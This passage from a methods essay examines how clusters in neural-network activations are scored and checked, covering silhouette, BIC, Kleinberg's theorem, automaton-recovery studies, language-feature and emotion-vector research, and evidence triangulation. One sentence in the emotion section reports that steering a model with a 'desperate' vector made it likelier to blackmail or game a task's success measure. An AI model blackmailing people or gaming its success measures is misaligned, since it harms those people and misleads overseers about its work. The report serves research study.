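| Two crescents joined by a few points | spectral clustering | k-means, single linkage | cutting a few links is cheap whatever the groups' shape |
| Two bell curves that overlap so much that their sum has one peak | mixture model | DBSCAN, HDBSCAN | no sparse region separates the groups |

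Success here means recovering the groups listed in the first column, but whether those groups are the right clusters is open to dispute. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) objects to using the ball and ring as a standard demonstration that k-means "does not work". The largest distances in the data are between points on the ring, so the ring is a poor cluster if members should be alike. The demonstration assumes that separation between clusters matters more than similarity within them.

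Many practitioners avoid single linkage because of chaining. Carlsson and Mémoli (2009), in *Multiparameter clustering algorithms*, say that practitioners prefer average and complete linkage because single linkage is insensitive to density and complete linkage tends to produce compact clusters.

### Two clusters on an evenly spread line

K-means returns k clusters whatever the data look like. Suppose that a large number of points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no gap or dense region anywhere. With k = 2, the best cut is at ½. The variance of an even spread of length L is L²/12, so it is 1/12 for the whole line and 1/48 within each half. The clustering has removed

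1 − (1/48) / (1/12) = 75%

of the variance. A report that "two clusters explain 75% of the variance" would be accurate, and there would still be no groups.

The silhouette does no better. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Take a point at x in the left half. Its mean distance to the right half is b = ¾ − x. Within the left half, the points on its two sides contribute a = x² + (½ − x)² = 2x² − x + ¼. Since a never exceeds b here, s = 1 − a/b, which is 0.67 at the end of the line, 0.75 at x = ¼ and 0 at the cut. Substituting u = ¾ − x turns a/b into 5/(8u) − 2 + 2u, and u runs from ¼ to ¾. The average over the half is therefore

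1 − 2 [ (5/8) ln 3 − 1 + ½ ] = 2 − (5/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.63

and the right half gives the same value by symmetry. A common rule of thumb treats a mean silhouette above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure. Comparing different values of k doesn't expose the problem either. Three equal clusters score 0.59 and four score 0.57, so the silhouette favours two, and it has no value for a single cluster.

DBSCAN handles this case better. Given evenly spaced points, it puts them all in one cluster if ε is large enough and labels them all noise if ε is too small. Random points are less regular, so DBSCAN with a small ε can report chance clumps as clusters.

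A null baseline gives the 0.63 some context. The researcher generates data without clusters, runs the same analysis on them, and checks whether the real data score higher. The result depends on which null the researcher chooses. Splitting a single bell curve at its mean removes only about 64% (2/π) of its variance, so evenly spread data would look clustered when compared with a bell-curve null, although neither contains two groups.

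### What the other scores presuppose

The silhouette score is based on the assumption that clusters are compact. If a tiny ball of points sits at the centre of a ring of radius R, a point on the ring is on average 4R/π ≈ 1.27R from the rest of the ring but only R from the ball. The point's silhouette score is therefore −0.21, even though single linkage separates the two shapes perfectly.

Information criteria choose the number of components in a mixture model by penalising extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion is

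BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

where L is the likelihood, p the number of parameters and n the number of points, and lower is better. It presupposes that the components have the right shape. On the even line, compare one bell curve with two of equal weight, centred on ¼ and ¾ with variance 1/48. If each point counts only its nearer component, the two models fit equally well. The farther component adds ln(1 + e^(−24t)) to the log-likelihood of a point at distance t from the middle, which averages about 0.069. With 200 points, −2 ln L falls by about 27, while the three extra parameters cost 3 ln 200 ≈ 16. BIC therefore prefers two components, because two bell curves approximate a flat line better than one does. Hennig makes the general point that a distribution very close to a given mixture may need more components, and quite different ones.

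In spectral clustering, researchers can use the eigengap to choose the number of clusters. A graph made of k disconnected parts has a Laplacian with k eigenvalues equal to zero. If the parts are almost disconnected, there are k small eigenvalues followed by a jump, so the researcher counts the eigenvalues before the largest jump. Using this rule means assuming that the graph has nearly separate parts. If the researcher links evenly spaced points on a line to their neighbours, the smallest eigenvalues are in the proportion 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on. The jumps keep widening, so the rule returns the largest number of clusters in the range the researcher considers, as long as that range is small compared with the number of points.

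The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same n points. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of points in cluster i of one grouping and cluster j of the other, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the cluster sizes. Writing C(m) = m(m − 1)/2 for the number of pairs among m points,

ARI = (Σ C(nᵢⱼ) − E) / (½[Σ C(aᵢ) + Σ C(bⱼ)] − E), with E = Σ C(aᵢ) · Σ C(bⱼ) / C(n)

E is the number of pairs expected to share a cluster in both groupings by chance, given the cluster sizes. For the k-means and single-linkage groupings of the twelve points, the adjusted Rand index is (25 − 21.6) / (38.5 − 21.6) ≈ 0.20. The two groupings agree on 39 of the 66 pairs, so correcting for chance lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.20.

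Researchers often use the ARI to compare clusters with known labels. This assumes that the algorithm should find the same grouping as the labels. Hennig warns that known classes need not form clusters in the data, and that other categories, perhaps unrecorded, may be just as real.

Another common check is stability, which is how well clusterings of different random samples of the data agree, as measured, for example, by ARI. Von Luxburg and Ben-David argue in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* that a clustering should reveal structure in the underlying distribution rather than accidents of sampling, and should become more reliable as data accumulate. Stability is useful for detecting such accidents, but it assumes that a clustering found repeatedly is worth having. On the even line, k-means cuts near the middle every time, and if the cut moves from 0.50 to 0.45, the ARI is still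 0.81. On a disc filled evenly with points, every diameter is an equally good cut, so separate samples give cuts at unrelated angles and an average ARI of about one third. Neither shape contains clusters, but the line passes the check because it has a single best cut.

These rules can also give very different numbers of clusters on real data. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested a claim that metaphors about time form just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they clustered embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) of metaphors written by 15 language models on 12 topics. A mixture model with BIC chose 22 to 41 clusters per topic, HDBSCAN 6 to 17, and the eigengap 4 to 23. All three methods give evidence against two clusters, as Schaeffer and colleagues conclude, but none of these numbers is a reliable count of the kinds of metaphor.

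### Choices made before the algorithm runs

In the four-input example, dividing one unit's activations by 5 turned a clear split by property A into a tie between A and B. The same thing can happen with any clustering algorithm that uses distances.

Choosing cosine over Euclidean distance discards the length of each activation vector. For vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so clustering by cosine similarity amounts to dividing every vector by its length and then using Euclidean distance. Among the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 10), the closest pair by Euclidean distance is (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas cosine treats (1, 0) and (10, 0) as identical. Subtracting each unit's mean can also change the clusters found with cosine, because it moves the origin, but it leaves Euclidean distances the same.

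Researchers often project activations to fewer dimensions before clustering. Keeping only the first principal component in the four-input example would delete B. In the metaphor data, the first two components accounted for 25% to 41% of the variance, and Schaeffer and colleagues needed 60 to 110 components to reach 90%. A two-dimensional plot can therefore merge groups that are far apart in the discarded directions.

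The projections t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbours together. For each pair of points, t-SNE computes a similarity that falls with distance, and then it arranges the points on a map so that their similarities there match. It adjusts the scale around each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Dense and sparse groups can therefore end up about the same size on the map, and the width of a gap is a poor guide to the original distance. UMAP works similarly, starting from a graph of nearest neighbours. Both can break a continuous cloud into islands, which a density-based algorithm will then label as clusters. Clustering before making the map is safer, although reducing the number of dimensions somewhat first can be reasonable because density is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

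The random seed matters because k-means can stop at a poor solution, such as the split by B in the four-input example. Starting from inputs 1 and 2, which share A, the algorithm assigns input 3 to the first centre and input 4 to the second. The centres move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the assignments stop changing. Two of the six possible pairs of starting inputs lead to this result. Running k-means from many starts and keeping the lowest total usually fixes this, but it can't resolve a tie like the one after rescaling.

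### Kleinberg's theorem

It would be convenient if some algorithm met every reasonable requirement. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that none can meet three simple ones. He considered any function that takes the distances between a fixed set of two or more points and returns a grouping:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the grouping.
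- **Richness.** For every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency.** If distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the grouping doesn't change.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency can't all hold. Richness implies that some distances d₁ put every point in its own cluster, and other distances d₂ put all the points in one cluster. If we multiply d₁ by a small enough number, every distance becomes smaller than the corresponding one in d₂. By scale invariance, every point is still in its own cluster. But consistency requires all the points to be in one cluster, because the new distances only shrink distances within the single cluster that d₂ produces.

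Excluding these two extreme groupings doesn't remove the problem. *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering* (Strazzeri and Sánchez-García, 2018) recounts Kleinberg's result that a clustering function with scale invariance and consistency can never return one grouping for one set of distances and a subdivision of that grouping for another.

Any two of the requirements are compatible, and single linkage can satisfy each pair with a different stopping rule. Stopping at k clusters violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. K-means with a fixed k violates both richness and consistency. According to *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017), k-means produces the same clusters after they are moved apart,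 but may not after they are tightened internally.

Most replies attribute the problem to the consistency axiom. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, give an example in which changes permitted by the axiom move some of six clusters further apart than others, so that the six form three groups. The six clusters may be as good as before, but three now look better, and an algorithm that satisfies consistency can't switch to them. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García similarly object that even if each half of a cluster shrinks until the halves are far apart relative to their size, the algorithm must still treat them as one cluster.

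Ackerman and Ben-David apply the requirements to quality scores instead. A permitted change must not make a grouping's score worse, but another grouping's score may improve more. They prove that the three requirements are then compatible, using a score called the relative margin. With one point from each cluster chosen as a centre, each remaining point has a ratio, which is its distance to the nearest centre divided by its distance to the second nearest. The relative margin is the lowest average ratio that any choice of centres gives, and lower is better. Rescaling all distances doesn't change the ratios, and a permitted change can't make the score worse. Setting distances to 1 within clusters and 10 between them gives any nontrivial grouping the best score.

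This answers the claim that clustering is incoherent, but it doesn't identify a best score. Ackerman and Ben-David's weakest link, which also satisfies the requirements, divides the longest step needed to connect a cluster by the shortest distance between clusters. When a tiny ball sits inside a ring that holds 90% of the points, weakest link scores separating the ball from the ring much better than cutting the whole figure in half. The relative margin, where lower is better, scores the halves slightly better, at most 0.50 compared with about 0.53 for the ball and ring.

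Other replies still focus on algorithms. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García require one function η to determine all the changes in distance, so that a distance d becomes η(d) between clusters and η⁻¹(d) within them. For example, every distance between clusters might double while every distance within them halves. They construct an algorithm that satisfies this weaker form of consistency and the other two axioms. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) restricts the data instead, and shows that a version of k-means meets all three axioms when the gaps between clusters are very large, which is probably not the case for most activation data.

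Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, let the algorithm return a tree rather than one grouping. Only single linkage then satisfies axioms similar to Kleinberg's, and practitioners often avoid that method because of chaining. Satisfying a plausible set of axioms evidently does not guarantee that an algorithm will suit a particular dataset.

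### True clusters or useful ones

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering* that researchers should study clustering in the context of its end use, not as an application-independent mathematical problem. They reject ranking algorithms independently of context, although researchers often rank them by how well they recover a dataset's "true" clusters. Choosing representative pictures for an image database requires every picture to be close to its cluster's centre, but a biologist delimiting a widespread species may have to accept very different individuals in one cluster.

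Hennig largely agrees, and gives an example in which even complete knowledge of the distribution doesn't determine what the clusters are. He combines five bell curves. Two share a centre, so there are four peaks, and two others are so close together that there are only three well-separated dense regions. K-means with five clusters divides the space differently from the five bell curves. Each result is correct under its own definition of a cluster, and more data would not resolve the differences.

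Hennig distinguishes constructive aims, such as dividing customers into convenient groups, from realist aims, such as discovering species. Researchers with a realist aim still have to decide what would count as a real group and how it would appear in the data, but evidence can prove them wrong. Hennig allows them to revise their definition after seeing the first results, but expects them to then confirm the clusters on new data.

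People who report clusters in a network's activations usually want to know whether the network itself distinguishes those kinds of input. The silhouette, BIC, the eigengap and stability all describe how points are arranged and, like decoding accuracy, can't show what later layers use. Testing whether the network makes the distinction therefore requires evidence from outside the clustering, such as whether the groups predict differences in the network's behaviour.

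## Clusters reported in network activations and outputs, checked by other means

Clusters are easiest to check against outside evidence when the network's task has a known solution. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on tasks of this kind, in which the network learns to recognise a set of strings that a finite automaton can also recognise. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each one. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of a's, using the states "even so far" and "odd so far".

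The smallest automaton for a language shows which distinctions a network has to make. Muškardin and colleagues used 59 languages, whose automata had at most 12 states, and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network and its automaton side by side on 2,000 strings. This gave about 10,000 hidden-state vectors per network, each labelled with the automaton's state at that moment. The clustering algorithms received the vectors without the labels.

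The score, called ambiguity, measures how mixed a cluster is:

−Σ p_q logₙ p_q

where p_q is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state q, and n is the number of states. It is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if every state is equally common. With eight states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores log₈ 2 ≈ 0.33. The table gives averages weighted by cluster size. For the two linear decoders, which did receive the labels, each predicted state counts as a cluster.

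| Method | Setting | Ambiguity | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | trained with labels | 0.004 | 8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | trained with labels | 0.009 | 8 |
| K-means | k = n | 0.395 | 8.5 |
| K-means | k = 4n | 0.068 | 33 |
| K-means | k = 8n | 0.018 | 67 |
| DBSCAN | radius 0.5 | 0.179 | 200 |
| DBSCAN | radius 1.5 | 0.050 | 99 |
| OPTICS | default | 0.134 | 156 |
| Mean shift | estimated bandwidth | 0.878 | 1.35 |
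| Mean shift | half of that | 0.073 | 37 |
| Mean shift | an eighth of that | 0.005 | 391 |

(The paper's main text gives values ten times smaller for the two decoders, which wouldn't change the comparison.)

Logistic regression, a linear decoder, separated the automaton's states without error in 91% of the networks. K-means did badly even when given the correct number of clusters. Vectors that share a state can form several separate groups, and k-means may then merge groups from different states. With eight times as many clusters as states, ambiguity was zero in 58% of the networks but still 0.67 in the worst one.

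An algorithm's settings often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Mean shift moves each point towards a nearby peak in density, and its bandwidth determines how large a neighbourhood it considers. With the bandwidth that a standard software library estimated, it usually found a single cluster, so a researcher without the automaton to check against might have concluded that the hidden states don't form groups. At an eighth of that bandwidth, it did about as well as the labelled decoders.

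Small clusters explain part of that success, since putting every vector in its own cluster would give an ambiguity of zero. Mean shift and OPTICS ran on only a quarter of the vectors, so the 391 clusters held about six vectors each, compared with about 150 for k-means with 67 clusters. Muškardin and colleagues accept that high accuracy is trivial when an algorithm hardly groups anything, but this slightly undersells their result. Random groups of six vectors, drawn from eight equally common states, would have an average ambiguity of about 0.67, so a score of 0.005 shows that nearby vectors usually share a state. It does not show that the hidden states fall into a small number of groups.

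OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN that is less sensitive to the choice of radius, may have scored poorly mostly because of how the analysis counted noise. Its average ambiguity, unweighted by cluster size, is only 0.006. Across 156 clusters, that adds up to about 0.94, roughly what one thoroughly mixed cluster and 155 pure ones would produce. The mixed cluster may consist of the points that OPTICS left out as noise.

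Finding more clusters than states isn't necessarily an error either. Muškardin and colleagues built some networks by hand so that each automaton transition, rather than each state, had its own cluster. They then added noise to the weights and retrained the networks to perfect accuracy. At a quarter of the estimated bandwidth, mean shift found 25 clusters on average in these networks, nearly always with zero ambiguity, although the automata had only about seven states. In networks trained from scratch, it found 136 on average. When a network's clustering was perfect, the team could build an automaton from the clusters, merge its redundant states and recover the original one. Recovering the automaton is much stronger evidence than a good silhouette score, because it shows that the clusters reproduce the rule the network had to learn.

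### Languages in a language model's features

Language models have no such automaton to compare with, so researchers usually check clusters against labels for the inputs. Some researchers cluster the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of numbers called features. Most of these features are zero for any one input. Researchers use them because many are easier to interpret than individual units.

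In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) collected 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and clustered the feature activations at the first layer of a Gemma-2 model. One method linked each prompt to its nearest neighbours and searched the resulting graph for densely connected groups. They compared this method with k-means and agglomerative clustering using Ward's rule.

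| Method | ARI with the languages | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour graph | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| K-means | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Random groups | 0.000 | −0.042 |

The silhouette ranks the three algorithms in the opposite order from the ARI. Without the language labels, someone relying on the silhouette would have chosen k-means, which matched the languages worst. The graph method doesn't require compact groups, which may be why it found more of the languages while scoring almost zero for compactness.

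Even the graph method's ARI of 0.315 is modest for languages as different as Thai, Korean and Polish, and the score was much lower in a smaller test. With 17 languages and 200 prompts per language, the ARI ranged from 0.016 to 0.031 across 18 settings. The default setting gave an ARI of 0.024 and 271 clusters. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data and regard the method as robust because its scores varied little between settings.

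The number of clusters explains some of the low score. If 271 clusters of equal size each contained only one language, the ARI would be only about 0.10, because most pairs of prompts in the same language would be in different clusters. The actual ARI of 0.024 is well below that, so the clusters probably mixed languages too. The silhouettes in this test were between 0.29 and 0.43, far higher than in the main comparison. Agreement between settings shows that the result is stable on those prompts, but it doesn't show that the method finds languages.

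After clustering, the system searches for individual features that distinguish the groups. The paper's main text describes comparing prompts by their labels, while its appendix describes comparing clusters. Comparing clusters would be circular, because the algorithm formed them from the same features. For example, when k-means cuts the evenly spread line in half, the means of the halves are about 3.5 within-half standard deviations apart. The paper's threshold for a noticeable difference is 0.3, so an evenly spread feature would easily pass it without containing any clusters. Using labels or new prompts that were not used in the clustering avoids this problem.

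### Labels that enter before the score

A claim about clusters can also rely openly on labelled data. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch to find out when and where the models came to separate phones (individual speech sounds), syllables, words and parts of speech. For each set of categories, they used linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate the labelled groups, then projected the activations onto those directions and computed the silhouette score on the projections.

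In the four-input example, grouping the inputs by property B gives a mean distance of 10 within a group and about 6.1 to the other group, so the silhouette is (6.1 − 10)/10 = −0.39. Projecting onto the second unit, which separates B, places the inputs at 1, −1, 1 and −1 and raises the silhouette to 1, although the network hasn't changed. A high silhouette after a labelled projection is therefore evidence, like a linear decoder's accuracy, that some directions separate the categories. It is not evidence that k-means would find those categories in the full layer.

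The projection can also create separation that doesn't generalise. For parts of speech, de Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted each projection to 480 of their 600 recorded words. The layers had up to 768 units, and a projection, like a linear decoder, can generally fit even random labels when there are more units than inputs. The silhouette on the training words could then be 1 for any labelling.

For this reason, they scored only held-out recordings. They also made sure that no word appeared in both the training and test data for parts of speech, so a projection would gain nothing by merely learning to recognise the recordings of one noun. Because ordinary acoustic differences can also separate categories, they ran the same analyses on a baseline model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound. Most of the speech models' linguistic scores rose above this baseline after about 10,000 training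 steps, but those for parts of speech took about 25,000.

Shuffling the labels tests the procedure rather than the training data. The researcher repeats the projection, split and scoring with random categories, and checks that the held-out silhouette score falls to about zero. For parts of speech, all three recordings of a word should get the same random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Otherwise, a projection that had only memorised words could beat the control.

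The study also includes a practical test of clusters found without labels. HuBERT, one of its two types of speech model, learns by predicting which k-means cluster a hidden stretch of sound belongs to. The clusters come from acoustic measurements in the first round of training and from the sixth layer of the first-round model in the second. De Heer Kloots and colleagues report that the second-round models had higher peak scores on every linguistic test. So the sixth-layer clusters were useful for learning linguistic structure, although this does not show that each one was a phone, a syllable or a word.

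### Emotions as categories or positions on a scale

Emotions are less clearly defined than categories such as phones, because psychologists describe them both as categories, like anger and joy, and as positions on continuous scales. The usual scales are valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is).

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) studied Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They asked three language models to name the emotion in each comment and recorded the activations. They trained a linear decoder to distinguish each pair of emotions and used its held-out accuracy as the distance between them. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which places the emotions on a map so that the distances between them match the measured distances as closely as possible.

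They also summarise a study by Anthropic, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions and averaged its activations to get one vector per emotion. According to the summary, the first principal component of these vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. Adding the "desperate" vector while the model was running made it more likely to resort to blackmail or to game the measure of success on a task, while adding the "calm" vector made it less likely to do either.

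Choi and Weber describe positive and negative emotions as forming clusters, but they judged this from two-dimensional maps and did not run a clustering algorithm. The maps show a V shape, with neutral near the point and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms. This supports an orderly arrangement, but the emotions could be spread continuously along the V rather than grouped into separate clusters.

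The two-dimensional maps also leave out most of the structure. For Gemma-2-9B, the distances among 20 emotions had a participation ratio of about 17, close to the maximum of 19, which 20 points reach when they are all equally far apart. The emotions were therefore almost equally distinct by this measure. If they had been exactly equally distinct, a two-dimensional map would have shown only 2/19, or about 11%, of the variation. Using decoding accuracy as the distance contributes to this, because accuracy can't exceed 1 and averaged above 0.9 at every layer. Two pairs of emotions that a decoder separates perfectly get the same distance, even if one pair is much further apart in the activations.

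The alignment with human ratings is better supported. Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled each map to fit published ratings of valence and arousal, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with the emotion names shuffled. The fit with the real names was significantly better than the shuffled fits in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral-7B's 32 and 34 of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's 80. They found broad alignment again when they replaced the decoder accuracies with cosine distances between average activations, so the regular pattern in the maps is not just a product of the decoders.

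Neither this alignment nor Anthropic's correlations can show whether emotions form separate clusters. Suppose a layer spreads texts evenly along a line from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), and people divide the line into three equal parts with different labels. A linear decoder can separate any two parts perfectly, and the average positions are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If each part shrank to a tight group around its average, there would be gaps between the groups, but the decoder accuracies, the averages and their correlation with human ratings would all stay the same.

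Distinguishing the two requires looking at individual texts, especially ambiguous ones. Choi and Weber's maps use only texts that the model classified correctly, which were 19.4% of the total for Gemma and 13.7% for Mistral. The misclassified texts tended to lie closer to the boundary between the model's predicted emotion and the one people had chosen. Excluding these texts makes the categories easier to compare but removes many of the cases that might fill the gaps between them.

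Steering experiments also don't show whether activations form separate clusters, because steering can move activations along a continuous scale as well as between clusters. When Choi and Weber steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct towards joy or anger, human raters gave the resulting sentences average valence scores of 7.29 and 1.08 out of 10, so the directions clearly affected the tone. But the angry sentences scored only 2.43 out of 10 for coherence, so that direction did not produce ordinary angry writing.

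The arrangement of the emotions also depends on the material used to study them. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six emotions in three models that process both text and images. They used seven sources, including stories, photographs of faces and synthetic scenes. The median RSA score was 0.95 between different models given the same source, but 0.66 between different sources given to the same model.

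One set of face photographs accounted for much of the largest change. In that set, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger, whereas in the other sources disgust was more often near anger and fear near surprise. A study using only one source could easily mistake such a pairing for a general fact about the models. Agreement with human ratings was more stable for valence than for arousal. With only six emotions, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so modest differences between these correlations mean little.

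### Two clusters or one dominant idea

The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute is about what language models write, not their internal activity. The original claim was that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Part of the evidence was a two-dimensional plot in which embeddings of metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters. Two models could write the same metaphor by very different internal processes, so even a correct count of these clusters would reveal little about the models' activations.

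The clustering algorithms Schaeffer and colleagues used gave evidence against there being two clusters, but they produced widely different numbers of clusters. Labelling the ideas in the texts gave a clearer result, with one dominant idea and many less common ones. This check doesn't depend on distances between embeddings, although someone still has to decide whether, say, a river and a stream count as the same idea.

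A long tail can look like two clusters on a plot of the first two principal components. Suppose 60% of the metaphors compare time to a river and eight other comparisons account for 5% each. Suppose also that metaphors with the same idea have identical embeddings and that all nine ideas are equally far apart. The first component then separates the river metaphors from the rest. It explains about 44% of the variance and places the other eight ideas at the same point. The second component can separate some of those eight, but it explains only 8% of the variance, so the plot mainly shows two groups.

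The correction weakens the claim that the answers are similar, but less than the change from two clusters to nine might suggest. If there were only two ideas, with shares of 60% and 40%, two randomly chosen metaphors would express the same idea 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With the nine ideas, they would match 38% of the time (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²).

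## Why agreement between analyses counts as evidence, and when it does not

Any single decoder, similarity score or clustering can mislead, so researchers often run several analyses and trust the conclusions they share. The argument for doing this runs as follows:

1. Every method can give a wrong result.
2. Different methods go wrong for different reasons.
3. Several methods are therefore unlikely to give the same wrong result by coincidence.
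4. So a claim on which they agree is more likely to be true.

This conclusion is close to what philosophers call the Variety of Evidence Thesis. *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences* describes it as the claim that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. Few people would dispute that, but it is harder to decide whether a decoder, a clustering and an RSA score computed from the same activations are varied in the right way.

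### From psychological tests to triangulation

Psychologists faced this problem with their tests. Two anxiety questionnaires may agree only because some people tick "yes" to everything. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different traits measured by the same method.

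The same check would work on networks. Suppose that, across the layers of a language model, a decoder's accuracy for truthfulness correlates at 0.6 with an RSA score for truthfulness, but at 0.9 with the decoder's accuracy for sentence length. The 0.6 correlation would then be weaker evidence that the two methods agree about truthfulness, because the scores may mostly reflect how much detail about the input each layer keeps.

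Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, credits Campbell with doing more than anyone else to develop the idea, and extends it to science in general. He describes a result as robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving or measuring it. His case for robustness starts from a comparison with long chains of reasoning. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of error, the whole chain is correct only 36% of the time. Independent methods have the opposite effect. If m methods each fail with probability p₀, the probability that all of them fail is

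p₀ᵐ

For three methods that each fail 30% of the time, this is 2.7%.

Epidemiologists, who often can't run experiments on the causes of disease, use the term triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as integrating results from approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. *Triangulating Evidence through the Inclusion of Genetically Informed Designs* (Munafò, Higgins and Davey Smith, 2021) discusses it as a complement to statistical methods for dealing with confounding and reverse causality. For example, comparing siblings is less vulnerable to differences in family background than comparing strangers, though it has weaknesses of its own.

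Lawlor and colleagues add that agreement is especially convincing when the analyses' biases would push the results in opposite directions. In neural networks, a flexible decoder tends to overestimate what a layer represents, because it can learn a property that the layer barely represents. K-means tends to underestimate it, because it misses properties with low variance. If both methods find the same property, neither bias explains the agreement.

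### What three agreeing results are worth

Wimsatt's formula gives the probability that every method fails. The probability that a claim is true once the methods agree also depends on how often the methods detect real structure and how plausible the claim was beforehand.

Suppose each of three analyses is positive with probability 0.8 if a structure exists and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the prior probability that it exists is 0.2. If the analyses are conditionally independent, three positives give

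0.2 × 0.8³ / (0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.3³) = 0.1024 / 0.1240 ≈ 0.83

Conditional independence means that, once we know whether the structure exists, learning one result does not change the probabilities of the others. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains why this makes evidence accumulate. Each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67, and the ratios of conditionally independent results multiply. Three positive results therefore raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, 1.78 and then 4.74, or probabilities of 0.40, 0.64 and 0.83.

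If the second and third analyses merely repeat the first, they are positive whenever it is. The calculation becomes

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40

which is the same as for one positive.

Real analyses fall between these extremes. Suppose there is some chance that the later two results are copies of the first, and that otherwise all three are independent.

| Chance of copying | Probability after three positives |
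|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Even a 10% chance that the analyses copy one another's results doubles the probability of three false positives, from 2.7% to 5.4%. Further agreement eventually weakens the evidence. With the same chance of copying, four positives out of four raise the probability that the structure is real to 0.75, but ten out of ten raise it only to 0.60. Ten independent methods that each detect 80% of real structures would all detect a real one only 11% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that the results depend on one another.

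The prior matters too. If the claim had a prior probability of 0.01, three independent positive results would raise it to 0.16. A method that can't give a negative result adds no evidence. K-means with two clusters always returns two clusters, so finding two has a likelihood ratio of 1. The result becomes informative only when the researcher compares the clusters with, for example, labels or a null baseline.

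### Errors that analyses share

Biologists learned about shared errors from the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that appeared in electron microscope images of bacteria. Stegenga and Menon recount how researchers in the 1950s and 1960s saw it with several techniques and took it for a real part of the cell. It later turned out to be an artefact of sample preparation, a step the techniques shared. Stegenga and Menon call such a shared step an inferential bottleneck.

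A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on one shared step. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified sample, which could have contained up to 5% protein without the tests detecting it. Biologists now accept the conclusion, but the criticism was fair, because contamination could have caused the same error in all six tests.

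Three analyses of one activation matrix use the same sample, and usually the same inputs, labels and preprocessing. In the medical experiments of Mishra and colleagues, for instance, Claude's phrasing may have helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Clustering the same answers, or comparing them by RSA, would not remove that clue.

Shared errors can also come from habits of thought. Wimsatt discusses twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals. The models seemed to differ in their assumptions, yet almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But when the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection in flour beetles, he found a strong effect. He then identified five unrealistic assumptions in the models, all of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three, and five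 models made all five. Wimsatt attributes this to a common habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

Researchers who analyse networks have a comparable habit of treating high-variance directions as the important ones. In the four-input example, RSA, k-means and the first principal component all favour property A over property B. All three results come from the larger scale of the first unit, so they are not separate findings, and rescaling that unit removes A's advantage in all of them.

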